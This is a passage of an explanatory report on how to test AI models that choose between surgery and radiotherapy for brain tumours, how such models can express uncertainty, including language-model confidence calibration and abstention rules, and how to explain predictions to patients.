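Researchers have therefore developed measures that test the predicted difference between treatments. Roblin, Cournède and Michiels (2025), in *Evaluation of machine-learning models to measure individualized treatment effects*, describe several, including the C-for-benefit. For survival at two years after surgery or radiotherapy, it would work as follows:

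1. The model predicts how much each patient would gain from surgery.
2. Researchers pair each surgical patient with a radiotherapy patient who has nearly the same predicted gain.
3. They calculate each pair's observed benefit. It is +1 if only the surgical patient survived, −1 if only the radiotherapy patient did, and 0 if both had the same outcome.
4. They compare pairs with different observed benefits. The C-for-benefit is the share of these comparisons in which the pair with the larger predicted gain also had the larger observed benefit.

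Suppose one pair has a predicted gain of 12 points, and only its surgical patient survived. Another pair has a predicted gain of 3 points, and both patients survived. The model ranked these pairs correctly. Random guessing would give a C-for-benefit of about 0.5.

Like other ranking measures, the C-for-benefit does not show whether the predicted gains are the right size. Some measures average the gap between predicted and observed benefit, while others estimate how well patients would do overall if doctors followed the model. Roblin and colleagues adapted several of these measures to studies in which some patients have short follow-up. They then used them to compare four machine learning methods with a standard regression on simulated data and on three cancer trials.

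No method was best on every measure. In the trials, neural networks were the best calibrated for benefit, while a type of random forest had the highest C-for-benefit. In a trial of the breast cancer drug trastuzumab, another type of forest had the highest estimated benefit for patients overall. A developer who reports only one measure could therefore choose the one that favours the product. None of this evidence concerns surgery or radiotherapy. The team also tested the methods by repeatedly dividing each trial's patients, not by using a separate trial.

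Comparing these pairs is fair on average only if treatments were assigned at random. In hospital records, two patients with the same predicted gain can differ in fitness. A model that predicted a gain of 18 points for everyone in the invented hospital would appear perfectly calibrated for benefit, because outcomes within the pairs would differ by an average of 18 points.

A simpler check is to divide patients into groups by predicted benefit and estimate the actual benefit in each group. *Individualised treatment effects of corticosteroids in IgA nephropathy*, a study of a kidney disease, did this with three groups of 186 patients. The estimated benefit was largest in the group with the highest predictions. *Heterogeneity in Treatment Effects of Reduced Versus Standard Dose of Cabazitaxel* divided patients into quarters to compare two doses of a prostate cancer drug. A doctor can understand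 such a result more easily than a C-for-benefit, but each group still needs enough patients on each treatment.

Trials in brain and spine tumours are small for this purpose. The brain metastasis trial with 31 radiosurgery patients could provide at most 31 pairs. The Patchell trial could provide 50, but these could only test advice about adding surgery to radiotherapy.

### When the operation changes

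A model that passed all these tests could soon become wrong if one of the treatments improved. The ROADS trial provides an example. Usually, a surgeon removes a brain metastasis and radiation oncologists treat the cavity about three weeks later. In the new sequence, the surgeon lines the cavity with collagen tiles containing radioactive caesium-131 before closing the wound, so radiation starts immediately.

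*Tile-Based Radiation Outperforms Postoperative Stereotactic Radiation Therapy in Resected Brain Metastases* (LaGrego, 2026) reports the results of a trial that randomised 230 patients at 32 American centres and analysed 204. Each had one metastasis of 2 to 7 cm that needed surgery.

| Outcome | Tiles (103 patients) | Radiotherapy after surgery (101 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrences at the surgical site | 1 | 12 |
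| Estimated recurrence there by 12 months | 1.3% | 15.4% |
| Radiation damage to brain tissue by 12 months | 5.3% | 5.7% |
| Median survival | 42.5 months | 17.6 months |

The investigators say that other studies need to confirm the survival difference. The trial was open-label, and GT Medical Technologies, which makes the tiles, supported it. The difference in recurrence is large, but its exact size is uncertain because the tile group had only one recurrence (hazard ratio 0.06, 95% confidence interval 0.01 to 0.46).

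A model trained on patients who had the older sequence might predict that a patient with an accessible 2.5 cm metastasis has a 15% one-year risk of local failure after surgery and a 10% risk after radiosurgery alone (both percentages are invented). It would then recommend radiosurgery. If the patient's hospital uses tiles and they work as well as they did in ROADS, the risk after surgery is nearer 1%, and the model should recommend surgery on the basis of local control. Testing the model on more patients from earlier years would not expose the error, because its prediction for the older sequence could be correct.

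Retraining would be slow because one recurrence among 103 patients gives a model almost no data on whose tumour returns after tiles. Developers could instead lower every surgical prediction by the average effect in the trial, but that assumes tiles help all patients equally. ROADS also had no group treated with radiosurgery alone, so it shows that a prediction for surgery may be out of date but not that surgery is now the better choice.

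### Testing a model on new patients

A prospective silent test can detect such changes. The hospital runs the model on current patients as they arrive, stores its recommendations, and hides them from doctors and patients. Researchers later compare the predictions with what happened. Unlike a test on old records, a silent test uses the information available on the day of the decision, including blank fields and late scan reports. Because the hospital stores the recommendations before anyone knows the outcomes, nobody can adjust the model to fit them.

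Silent testing does not remove confounding by indication, because doctors still choose the treatments. But researchers can ask each tumour board to record, before treatment, how fit the patient is, why it chose surgery or radiotherapy, and whether it would have accepted the other. These records contain facts that registries lack and show which patients can be compared fairly.

The TRIPOD+AI reporting checklist, published in 2024, helps readers judge studies that develop or test prediction models. It covers where the patients came from, how the team measured the inputs and outcomes and handled missing data, and how well the model performed, including its calibration. These details would help a reader see, for example, that an "external" cohort came from the same registry as the development data.

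A study can complete a reporting checklist and still be unsound. Ding and colleagues followed an earlier version of TRIPOD, and their data still didn't include lung function. TRIPOD+AI is also designed for predictions, so a team could report every item on it and still have no good evidence that one treatment works better than another.

DECIDE-AI, a 2022 reporting guideline, applies to the first small studies in which doctors see a model's output while treating patients. Under it, studies should report who used the system, what training they had, how the system fitted into their work, how often they followed the advice, and what errors or harm occurred. Such a study can reveal that surgeons misread a predicted benefit or that the output arrives after the tumour board has met, but it is usually too small to show whether patients live longer.

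To show that a model picks the treatment with the better outcome, researchers need a randomised trial of AI-supported decisions. The trial randomly assigns some tumour boards to see the model's recommendations and others not to, then compares outcomes for all their patients. Randomising whole boards is better than randomising patients within one board, because its members might apply what they learned from the model to every patient. Randomisation keeps confounding by indication from affecting the comparison. The trial tests the model together with the doctors' response to it.

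The main difficulty is the number of patients a trial would need. Suppose the model changes the treatment of 10% of patients, and two-year survival among them rises by 10 percentage points. Survival across all patients then rises by only one point, for instance from 50% to 51%. By the usual sample-size formula, a trial with an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level would need about 39,000 patients in each group, and more if it randomised whole tumour boards instead of individual patients.

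A more efficient design would randomise only patients for whom the board and the model recommend different treatments and both treatments are reasonable. Half would receive the treatment recommended by the board and half the one recommended by the model. The trial would need about 770 patients to detect a difference between 50% and 60% survival. If the recommendations differed in one case in ten and every eligible patient agreed to take part, boards would have to review about 7,700 patients. By comparison, the most informative randomised trial of surgery against radiosurgery for brain metastases had 64 patients when it closed.

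## How can a model state how unsure it is?

A hospital that uses a model before anyone has run such a trial relies on estimates that may be wrong, but the model's output can at least include how wrong they might be. In an invented example, a model predicts that a patient with a brain metastasis has an 82% chance of tumour control at two years after surgery and a 78% chance after radiosurgery. The screen shows "surgery recommended", but the 95% interval for the difference runs from −9 to +17 percentage points, so surgery might be anywhere from 9 points worse to 17 points better. The data don't establish which treatment is better, and the label hides this because a patient whose interval ran from +2 to +6 would get the same one.

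### Three different uncertainties

Some uncertainty, called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from chance in the patient's course. Even if the 82% is exactly right, control will fail in 18 of every 100 such patients, and nobody can predict which ones. More records of the same kind do not reduce this uncertainty, but a new measurement, such as a genetic test, might.

The model may also be unsure because it has learned from too few similar patients, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty. If the 82% is based on 70 similar patients, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 91%. With 7,000 patients, it would probably be within a point of 82%.

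The uncertainty in the predicted difference between two treatments combines the errors in both predictions. If each prediction is uncertain by 9.2 points in either direction and the errors are independent, the difference is uncertain by √(9.2² + 9.2²), or 13 points, so the interval around a 4-point difference runs from −9 to +17. In a simple comparison of two groups, about 70 patients per treatment would provide this precision, but developers would need about 770 for the interval to exclude zero. With 20,000 per treatment, they could be confident that surgery was better on average and still be unable to tell this patient whether her tumour would return.

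Most intervals account for small sample sizes but not for confounding by indication, so the true uncertainty around the 4-point estimate may be wider than the interval of −9 to +17.

### Ensembles, Bayesian models and conformal prediction

An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task on different data or from different starting points. To get an interval for the treatment difference, developers could train 1,000 pairs of surgery and radiosurgery models, each on a random resample of the patients. They would calculate the difference from each pair, sort the results and discard the 25 lowest and 25 highest. The range of the remaining 950 is the interval, and its width shows how much the estimate depends on which patients happened to be in the data. There is no guarantee that 95% of such intervals contain the true difference, because all the models can be wrong in the same way.

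A Bayesian model starts with a range of plausible values for its internal numbers, which is then narrowed using patient data. Developers draw many sets of values from the narrowed range, calculate the treatment difference for each set, and report the middle 95% of the results, called a credible interval. The true difference has a 95% probability of lying in this interval, but only if the model's assumptions are correct.

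This approach can show how likely a benefit of a given size is, which a label can't. Suppose the interval of −9 to +17 came from a Bayesian model and the uncertainty followed a bell curve. The probability that surgery is better at all would be about 73%. If the patient thought an operation worthwhile only for a gain of at least 5 points, the probability of such a gain would be about 44%, but the software would still recommend surgery.

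Conformal prediction sets the width of an interval from the errors a model has already made. Suppose a model predicts survival in months after radiosurgery. The developers take 99 patients whose survival is known and whose data the model has never used, and sort the prediction errors by size. If the 95th smallest is seven months, every new prediction gets an interval of seven months in either direction. On average, at least 95% of new patients will have survival times inside their intervals, even if the model is poor, although a poor model will have wide intervals. The guarantee requires new patients to come from the same population as the 99, so it can fail at another hospital or after treatment changes.

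The guarantee also applies only to outcomes that are eventually observed. Nobody can observe the treatment difference, so this basic version could not have produced the interval of −9 to +17 for it. Extensions to treatment effects exist, but unrecorded confounding can still bias them when they use hospital records. For a yes-or-no outcome such as tumour control, conformal prediction gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a range. At 95% confidence, a patient with an 82% chance of control would usually get a set containing both control and failure, which reflects the uncertainty but is little help in making a decision.

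### Why an average guarantee can fail a rare patient

Suppose a hospital applies 95% intervals to 1,000 patients, of whom 900 have common kinds of metastasis and 100 have a rare kind. The intervals contain the true outcome for 891 of the first group (99%) and 59 of the second (59%). Overall, that is 950 of 1,000 patients, or 95%, but a patient with the rare kind who relied on that figure would be badly misled.

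Developers can calibrate the intervals separately for the rare group if it has enough patients. With fewer than 19, the method above cannot produce a finite 95% interval. Even with separate calibration, the coverage holds only on average across the group, which may itself include unusual patients. Similarly, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) argue in *Unanimously Wrong* that a threshold for withholding a language model's answers can be valid on average but badly wrong within a subgroup, so they set separate thresholds for different types of question.

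Bayesian models and ensembles can give wider intervals for unusual patients, but whether they do has to be tested. *Uncertainty Estimation in Cancer Survival Prediction* (Loya, Poduval and colleagues, 2020) proposed a Bayesian survival model because the popular models of the time often made high-confidence predictions for patients unlike those in the training data.

### The UCSF study of meningioma scans

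A team at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) has tested intervals for measuring brain tumours, but not for choosing a treatment. Measurements can affect that choice because doctors may decide to treat a meningioma they had been observing if repeat scans show growth. The paper is *Segmenting with confidence through uncertainty quantification for brain tumor imaging* (Guennoun, Nedelec and colleagues, 2026), and UCSF announced the work in *Can Uncertainty Scores Help Experts Trust AI Brain Tumor Analysis*.

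The system uses five neural networks. For each voxel, a tiny block of the scan, every network outputs an amount of evidence for tumour and an amount against. Adding one to each amount gives the two numbers that define a probability distribution. Evidence of 8 for and 0 against gives 9 and 1, and an average tumour probability of 90%. Evidence of 89 for and 9 against gives 90 and 10, which has the same average but a much narrower spread. The system combines the five distributions and draws 1,000 samples for each voxel. The low end of the volume interval counts only voxels that are confidently tumour, while the high end includes every voxel that is plausibly tumour.

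Guennoun and colleagues trained the networks on 1,655 MRI scans from 788 patients and tested them on 68 scans from 43 other UCSF patients and on 353 patients from Duke University. A neuroradiologist with six years of experience corrected the outlines on the UCSF test scans voxel by voxel, supervised by one with 12 years. Neuroradiologists also identified ambiguous regions and rated how difficult the scans were.

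The main test of the intervals was coverage, the share of scans whose 95% interval contained the reference volume.

| Method | Coverage at UCSF | Coverage at Duke |
|---|---|---|
| Five networks of mixed designs | 93% | 72.8% |
| Five networks of one design | 87% | 60.6% |
| Monte Carlo dropout (two settings) | 66% and 72% | 17.6% to 20.7% |

Monte Carlo dropout, a common way to approximate a Bayesian model, runs one network repeatedly with random parts switched off. It gave the narrowest intervals, but the true value fell outside them far more often than it should have. Mixing network designs helped, although the gap between 93% and 87% at UCSF is only about four scans. The advantage is more convincing because the ranking was the same at Duke, which had many more patients.

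The drop at Duke matters more for a hospital thinking of buying such a system. The mixed networks outlined the tumours as accurately there as at UCSF, with a median overlap score of 0.93 at both (1 is perfect), but more than a quarter of their 95% intervals at Duke missed the reference volume. A hospital that checked only the accuracy of the outlines would not have noticed this. Software had removed the skull from the Duke images, which may explain part of the drop.

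The study did not measure trust, and Guennoun and colleagues write that the effect on radiologists' work and clinical decisions was beyond its scope. Intervals tended to be wider for scans that a neuroradiologist found difficult, but the difference was not statistically significant. UCSF's article says that the method could substantially increase trust, and it reports the external test as a success without mentioning the drop in coverage. Because coverage was lower on the Duke scans, radiologists had less reason to trust those intervals than the UCSF ones.

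### A score for patients with brain metastases

Wang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *A personalized Uncertainty Quantification framework for patient survival models*, took a different approach, which produces a score for each patient instead of an interval. They used data on 1,383 patients who had radiosurgery for brain metastases between 2015 and 2020, with 32 features per patient. The idea is that a prediction deserves more confidence if the model gives similar predictions to similar patients. Calculating the score takes five steps:

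1. Compare the new patient with every training patient. The comparison uses a clinical points score for the risk of new growth in the brain, plus the number of features on which the two patients differ.
2. Sort the training patients by similarity and divide them into ten groups.
3. Average the model's predictions within each group, giving more weight to the most similar patients.
4. Rank the groups by how close their average is to the new patient's prediction.
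5. Compare the two rankings. The score is the share of pairs of groups in which the more similar group also has the closer prediction.

Ten groups form 45 pairs. If 36 are in the expected order, the patient's score is 0.8. The calculation does not need the new patient's outcome, so a doctor could see the score on the day of the decision.

The team assessed each model as a whole by raising the minimum score step by step, leaving out patients who scored below it, and recalculating the AUC for the rest. They called the largest percentage rise in AUC the "model uncertainty". The table shows this figure beside each model's concordance index, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

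| Model | Growth in the brain: index | Growth in the brain: "uncertainty" | Growth or death: index | Growth or death: "uncertainty" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cox regression | 0.57 | 3.28% | 0.72 | 19.30% |
| Survival forest | 0.55 | 1.79% | 0.65 | 17.54% |
| Neural network | 0.58 | 1.56% | 0.63 | 15.00% |

By this measure, the models were most certain about growth in the brain, which they predicted little better than guessing, with an index of 0.55 to 0.58. This makes it hard to accept Wang, Gupta and colleagues' explanation that the low figures come from a close link between radiosurgery data and that outcome. A better explanation is that the AUC rises when the score successfully picks out unreliable predictions. If so, the score worked fairly well for growth or death but barely worked for growth alone. Choosing the cut-off with the highest AUC also makes the score look better than it is.

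A patient's score also can't reveal an error that the model repeats for all similar patients. Because every patient had radiosurgery, the framework cannot show whether surgery would be better. The study used a single dataset, and its definition of similarity depends on a points score specific to brain metastases.

### Confidence in language models

A language model's confidence is harder to measure because its output is text. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) evaluates 27 methods for measuring it. Four use the confidence the model states, 13 use agreement between repeated answers, and 10 use the probabilities of the word fragments the model generates.

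The simplest method is to ask the model for a percentage, but many models give a high figure whether they are right or wrong. In *Performance of the Large Language Models*, which used a Chinese nursing examination, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 out of 10 or higher on 232 of 237 answers, including 67 of the 71 it got wrong.

Newer models vary in how closely their stated confidence matches their accuracy. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 examination questions each, 100 from each of 20 specialties, and measured the average gap between stated confidence and the share of correct answers. The gap was about 6 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, 9 for Gemini 2.5 and 13 for GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 was the second most accurate model but ranked fifth of six on this measure because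 it was overconfident. Averaged over the models, the gap ranged from 4 points for questions about skin to 14 for social and preventive medicine, so a hospital can't assume that a good overall figure applies to brain tumours.

Researchers can ask a model each question many times and compare its stated confidence with how often its answers agree. In *Confidence Measurement Metrics in Multimodal Large Language Models for Ultrasound-Based Radiology Cases*, Han, Shin and colleagues (2026) gave four models 94 multiple-choice diagnostic cases, 20 times each. The AUCs below show how often a correct answer had a higher confidence value than a wrong one.

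| Model | Most frequent answer correct | AUC, stated confidence (first run) | AUC, agreement over 20 runs | AUC, both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 68 of 94 (72%) | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 | 64 of 94 (68%) | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 52 of 94 (55%) | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o | 44 of 94 (47%) | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

The combined measure multiplies an answer's share of the runs by its average stated confidence. If a model chooses surgery in 12 of 20 runs (60%) with an average confidence of 80%, surgery scores 48. It gave the highest AUC for three of the four models, but with 94 cases many of the differences could be due to chance. For Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, the first stated confidence was almost useless, but agreement between runs was informative. GPT-4o's answers were very consistent, but most were wrong.

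A model can give the same wrong answer every time, so agreement among its answers is only a limited guide to whether they are right. Wang, Wang and Yang ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, eight times on each question from a medical examination. All eight answers matched on 746 questions, and on 100 of those (13.4%) the shared answer was wrong. On a harder set of expert questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models probably make fewer such errors, but they can still repeat an answer that no one else supports, as Claude 3.5 Sonnet did on one of the sarcoma cases.

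The probability a model assigns to its answer is somewhat more reliable than the confidence it states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* compared the two on 2,487 American examination questions and found that the probability of the answer letter was better calibrated for every model, though only very slightly for GPT-4o. A plan for a brain metastasis has no answer letter, and a model can describe the same operation in many ways, so this method would need the treatment options fixed in advance.

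A model should also detect when a summary lacks the facts it needs. *When Confidence Fails* (Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two ways, using 500 questions and five models. The first test added warnings that clinical details might be missing. Accuracy barely changed, with GPT-5 staying between 82% and 84%. But no details had been removed from the questions, so a model unaffected by the warnings was not necessarily overconfident. The second test replaced the correct option with "insufficient information to determine the correct answer". Some models still chose wrong treatments or diagnoses with high confidence. This test is also imperfect, because the question may contain enough information to work out the answer that was removed. Deleting the patient's general condition or the tumour's position from a case summary would be closer to what happens before a tumour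 board.

All these tests except the last have a correct answer to compare with. When a language model is 95% confident in "surgery", the figure might mean that most tumour boards would recommend surgery, or that surgery gives a better outcome than radiotherapy. The model could be right about what most boards would recommend even when nobody knows which treatment gives the better outcome.

### When to withhold advice

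A hospital can set rules for when the model should give no recommendation and refer the case to the tumour board. The rules might cover cases where an essential fact is missing, the patient is unlike those in the training data, repeated runs give different answers, or the interval for the difference between treatments includes zero. If the board already reviews every case, it starts these cases without the model's suggestion. The rules matter more if the hospital uses the model to decide which cases get a full discussion.

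The best threshold for withholding a recommendation depends on the harm of each kind of mistake. It makes sense for the model to withhold its recommendation and refer the case when the chance that the recommendation is wrong, multiplied by the harm it would cause, exceeds the harm of a referral. If an unreviewed wrong recommendation does ten times as much harm as a referral, the model should refer every case with more than a 10% chance of error. This works only if its estimates of the chance of error are accurate.

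Wang, Wang and Yang built ProbeGuard, a system that does not depend on accurate percentages. When a model gives the same answer eight times, ProbeGuard checks whether the eight explanations support one another. It then retrieves evidence for other answers and asks the model again. Across the models and question sets tested, the models changed wrong unanimous answers in 14.0% to 26.5% of cases and correct ones in 3.3% to 5.5%. ProbeGuard combines the two checks into a score. The developers use questions with known answers to find a score threshold above which the error rate is below a chosen limit, with a stated level of confidence.

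With a limit of 15%, the rule answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions and got 9.0% of those wrong. Answering all of them would have produced an error rate of 13.4%, already under the limit. Per 1,000 such questions, the figures work out roughly as follows:

| | Answer everything | Withhold under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers given | 866 | 503 |
| Wrong answers given | 134 | 50 |
| Answers withheld | 0 | 447 |

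The rule prevents 84 wrong answers and withholds 363 correct ones, a little over four for each error avoided. That may be worthwhile for a decision about brain surgery but not for a routine question. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) similarly reports correct, wrong and withheld recommendations per 100 patients, which a tumour board could use more easily than an AUC. Boie and colleagues also conclude that no single threshold suits every use.

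Referring too many cases takes up specialists' time and can delay treatment. A patient with spinal cord compression could lose the ability to walk while waiting for a weekly meeting. Referring too few lets wrong plans go ahead without the discussion that might have caught them. A rule can also make both errors, referring many ordinary cases while letting through confident but wrong advice about a rare tumour.

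Testing a rule takes more cases than most brain tumour studies have. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of a model's recommendations are wrong, researchers need at least 59 recommendations with no errors, and more if they try several thresholds. The vestibular schwannoma study in Freiburg had 35 patients. Researchers must also decide what counts as an error. If they judge recommendations against the board's decision, the rule limits how often the model disagrees with the board, not how often patients get the worse treatment.

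A rule that requires the interval to exclude zero would rule out a recommendation for the patient with predictions of 82% and 78%. It would do the same for most patients with a similar choice, because few datasets in this field have the 770 comparable patients per treatment needed. A hospital that wanted to use the model for these patients could show the board both predictions, the interval (−9 to +17 in this case) and the number of similar patients behind each prediction, instead of a recommendation.

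## How should that uncertainty be explained to patients?

When surgery and radiotherapy offer similar tumour control, the choice depends largely on how the patient feels about the treatments' other effects. One patient may dread an operation, while another may find it harder to live with a tumour that is still there. In shared decision-making, the doctor explains the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters to them, and they choose a treatment together. An AI prediction can help the doctor explain the likely results, but only if the doctor can also explain how uncertain the prediction is.

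### When either treatment is reasonable

*Surgery versus radiosurgery for vestibular schwannoma* (Colombo, Maye and colleagues, 2023) describes a Manchester clinic for patients whom the tumour board considers suitable for both treatments. In a single appointment, a surgeon presents the case for surgery, an oncologist presents the case for radiosurgery or radiotherapy, and a specialist nurse helps the patient ask questions. Of 354 patients, 134 (38%) chose radiosurgery, 116 (33%) chose to keep monitoring the tumour and 94 (27%) chose surgery. More than 90% had come to the clinic because their tumour was growing, so many chose to wait despite the growth.

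Surgery was more common among patients without useful hearing (44%) than among those with it (21%), probably because an operation can destroy hearing, which matters less to someone who has already lost it. Among patients over 70, 62% chose radiosurgery. The study did not measure whether patients were later glad of their choice, and it did not compare them with patients at an ordinary clinic.

Many patients have less of a choice. *Shared decision-making in neurosurgery*, a scoping review, cites a survey in which 69% of schwannoma patients had heard about only one treatment, usually surgery. In another survey, 16% of 414 patients who had an operation felt pressured into it. The specialist a patient sees also matters. *Identification and synthesis of decision-making factors in vestibular schwannoma treatment* (Segers, Borsetto and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which nearly all patients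 who saw only a radiotherapy specialist had radiotherapy, although some may have seen that specialist because they already wanted it. Patients who received conflicting advice from several specialists reported more confusion and fatigue.

Patients differ in how involved they want to be in the decision. In a study of 133 brain tumour patients, cited in *A scoping review* (Bras, Hoogendoorn and colleagues, 2025), 46% preferred to share the decision with their doctor, 40% wanted a more active role and 14% wanted a passive one. A brain tumour can also impair a patient's ability to understand and compare options. A doctor therefore needs to ask how much the patient wants to know and decide, and to check what they have understood.

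### When a model optimises the wrong outcome

A model trained to maximise survival doesn't account for anything else the patient cares about. One treatment for glioblastoma uses a device worn on the shaved scalp that passes electric fields through the tumour. In another study that Bras and colleagues cite, eight patients had not used the device. Four said having to shave their head was a reason, and three said the device's visibility was. A survival model would recommend the device to anyone predicted to live longer with it.

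Patients also differ in how much they value living longer. In interviews with nine people whose lung cancer had spread to the brain, some wanted to live as long as possible whatever their quality of life, while others wanted a good life for as long as it lasted or hoped above all to avoid a drawn-out death. An AI trained to a single target would therefore not suit all of them.

Researchers can put numbers on such preferences. Lester-Coll, Dosoretz and colleagues (2016), in *Health State Utilities for Patients with Brain Metastases*, used the standard gamble with 24 patients and 31 oncology nurses. In this method, a person imagines living in a given state of health, then considers a gamble that would bring either perfect health or death. If they would accept at most a 20% risk of death, that state scores 0.8 on a scale where 0 is death and 1 is perfect health.

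In an invented example, a model predicts an average survival of 24 months after surgery and 23.5 months after radiosurgery, so it recommends surgery. Recovery from the operation takes three months. Two patients both score their usual health at 0.8. One would find the recovery miserable and scores it at 0.5, while the other would hardly mind it and scores it at 0.8. Multiplying each month by its score gives:

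| | Surgery | Radiosurgery | Higher total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 24 months | 23.5 months | Surgery |
| Recovery scored at 0.5 | (3 × 0.5) + (21 × 0.8) = 18.3 | 23.5 × 0.8 = 18.8 | Radiosurgery |
| Recovery scored at 0.8 | 24 × 0.8 = 19.2 | 23.5 × 0.8 = 18.8 | Surgery |

The model's predictions are the same for both patients, but its recommendation suits only one of them. Doctors don't need to do this calculation in the clinic, and the differences here are far smaller than the likely error in the predictions. The scores also poorly represent some concerns, such as fear of dying during surgery, which doesn't depend on how many months recovery takes. It is more useful to show patients the predictions for survival, tumour control and side effects separately, and let them say which matters most.

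### Words, numbers, pictures and ranges

Most research on presenting risks comes from other cancers or from hypothetical choices. The systematic review *Communicating treatment risks and benefits to cancer patients* includes a survey about five-year survival in which 43% of patients wanted both words and numbers, 28% only words and 8% only numbers. Words alone are risky because "likely" can mean 60% to one person and 90% to another.

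A popular picture is the icon array, a grid of, say, 100 small figures with the people who have a given outcome shown in colour. The same review describes a randomised experiment in which participants who saw four survival pictures two at a time read them more accurately than those who saw all four at once. A patient choosing between surgery, radiosurgery and observation might therefore find it easier to compare two options first and then add the third.

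A picture can also upset people. In *Exploring Cancer Survivor Needs and Preferences for Communicating Personalized Cancer Statistics*, a qualitative study, six participants preferred icon arrays, four preferred pie charts and one preferred bar charts. One participant, shown a 38% chance of survival, found the pie chart less shocking than the icon array. Software could easily offer both of these formats.

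People's reactions to ranges vary more. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* reports that in studies of environmental risks, 25–49% of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, while 8–20% saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. In small focus groups on breast screening, a graph with a confidence interval confused women with less education and lowered their trust in the information. Women with more education were more accepting and generally thought patients should see the interval.

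*Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models*, a paper on AI and other prediction tools, reports that patients in focus groups generally wanted to know how uncertain their own prediction was. A group for people with Ewing sarcoma, a bone cancer, thought doctors should describe the most likely result and then the uncertainty around it. The focus groups suggest that doctors should do this in plain words, without expecting the patient to read a graph.

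Another approach, one of several in *Improving communication of prognostic uncertainty in advanced illness*, is to describe the best and worst cases. For surgery, the best case might be a quick recovery and no regrowth, and the worst might be a stroke during the operation. A doctor should not use the ends of the model's interval as these cases, because they give a range for the average difference between treatments, not for one patient's possible outcomes.

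These studies don't show which format would best help a patient choose between surgery and radiosurgery. In *What Affects Perceived Trustworthiness of Online Medical Information*, participants chose between monitoring and removal of part of a kidney, both before and after seeing a prediction tool. A useful test for surgery and radiosurgery could follow the same design and count how many people change their minds. It should also measure whether people can repeat the figures and whether they understand the overall message, as *Presenting decision-relevant numerical information to Dutch women aged 50–70* does for breast cancer treatment. A patient might remember "82 and 78" but wrongly conclude that surgery is clearly better.

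### How patients react to AI advice

Few studies have followed patients who received AI advice about a real treatment. Most studies instead ask people to imagine a consultation. Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher (2025), in *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, randomly assigned 1,606 American adults to read one of four results of an imaginary lung scan. The radiologist advised either a repeat scan in six months or immediate further tests, and the AI agreed, disagreed or was absent.

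| What participants read | Agreement with the radiologist (1 to 6) | Chose the radiologist's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 4.57 | 63.0% |
| AI and radiologist agreed | 4.55 | 63.3% |
| Radiologist advised more testing than the AI | 4.63 | 64.5% |
| Radiologist advised less testing than the AI | 4.01 | 47.9% |

Disagreement lowered confidence only when the radiologist advised less than the AI did. A surgeon who suggests watching a small meningioma when a model recommends treatment might face the same reaction. The effect is harder to predict when a model favours surgery and the doctor favours radiosurgery, because both are active treatments. The experiment also suggests that doctors gain little by telling patients that the AI agrees with the doctor's advice.

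How the doctor uses the AI may also affect patients' trust. In *Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust*, Schaffernak, Cecil and colleagues (2026) gave people in Germany four imaginary eye consultations. In their first experiment, with 489 people, trust averaged 5.00 out of 7 when the AI suggested a diagnosis and 5.37 when it only highlighted features of the images. In the second, with 570 people, this difference appeared when the doctor looked at the images and the AI's output together, but not when the doctor had first judged the images alone. Participants' willingness to follow the advice did not differ significantly in either experiment, so a small loss of trust may not change what patients do.

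The label "AI" may itself put people off. In *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions*, a survey based on hypothetical cases, participants trusted a doctor working alone most and a doctor using AI least, yet they preferred decisions made by a doctor using a conventional risk calculator. A calculator and an AI model can serve much the same purpose, but the survey did not establish that the label caused the difference.

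Chai, Abraham and colleagues (2026), in *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians coexists with high willingness*, surveyed 110 men whose prostate cancer was being monitored and who faced a similar choice between waiting and treatment. Their median trust score was 8 out of 10 for urologists and 6 for AI. If an AI recommended treatment, only five would reject the advice outright, but none would accept it without checking. Most would want to consult a doctor or do their own research. These men are probably more engaged than most patients, because the survey mainly reached readers of a newsletter about monitoring and only about 5.5% of its subscribers replied.

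There is one trial in patients awaiting real operations, although their care did not involve AI. Gökmen and Demir Gökmen (2026), in *Patient‐Centred Communication About AI‐Related Information in Perioperative Care*, randomised 120 people at a Turkish hospital. A nurse talked to half of them about AI for five to seven minutes, explaining that it may support staff but does not replace them, that its information can be uncertain, and that the care team remains responsible. The others had an equally long talk about routine preparation. Anxiety just before surgery averaged 9.3 points after the talk about AI and 12.5 after the talk about preparation.

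Anxiety fell by at least two points in 48 of the 60 patients who heard about AI but in only one of the other 60, a surprisingly large difference. Patients and nurses knew who had received which talk, and patients rated their own anxiety soon afterwards, so some may have given the answers they thought the nurse wanted. The talk costs little and its content is sensible, but another hospital should repeat the trial before anyone relies on an effect of this size.

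### Explaining 82 against 78

The wording below is for the patient whose predicted tumour control is 82% after surgery and 78% after radiosurgery. It assumes that the metastasis is small and accessible, and that the tumour board judged the case before seeing the prediction and supports either treatment. Nobody has tested this wording on patients.

| What the doctor could say | Why the sentence is there |
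|---|---|
| "We reviewed your case ourselves, and we think an operation and radiosurgery are both reasonable." | It names both options, and it tells the patient that doctors formed their own view. |
| "We then used an AI model, which learned from earlier patients, to estimate how well each might work." | The patient learns where the figures come from and can ask about them. |
| "Out of 100 people like you, it expects the tumour to stay under control for two years in about 82 after surgery and 78 after radiosurgery." | Using 100 people and two years for both treatments makes the figures easy to compare. |
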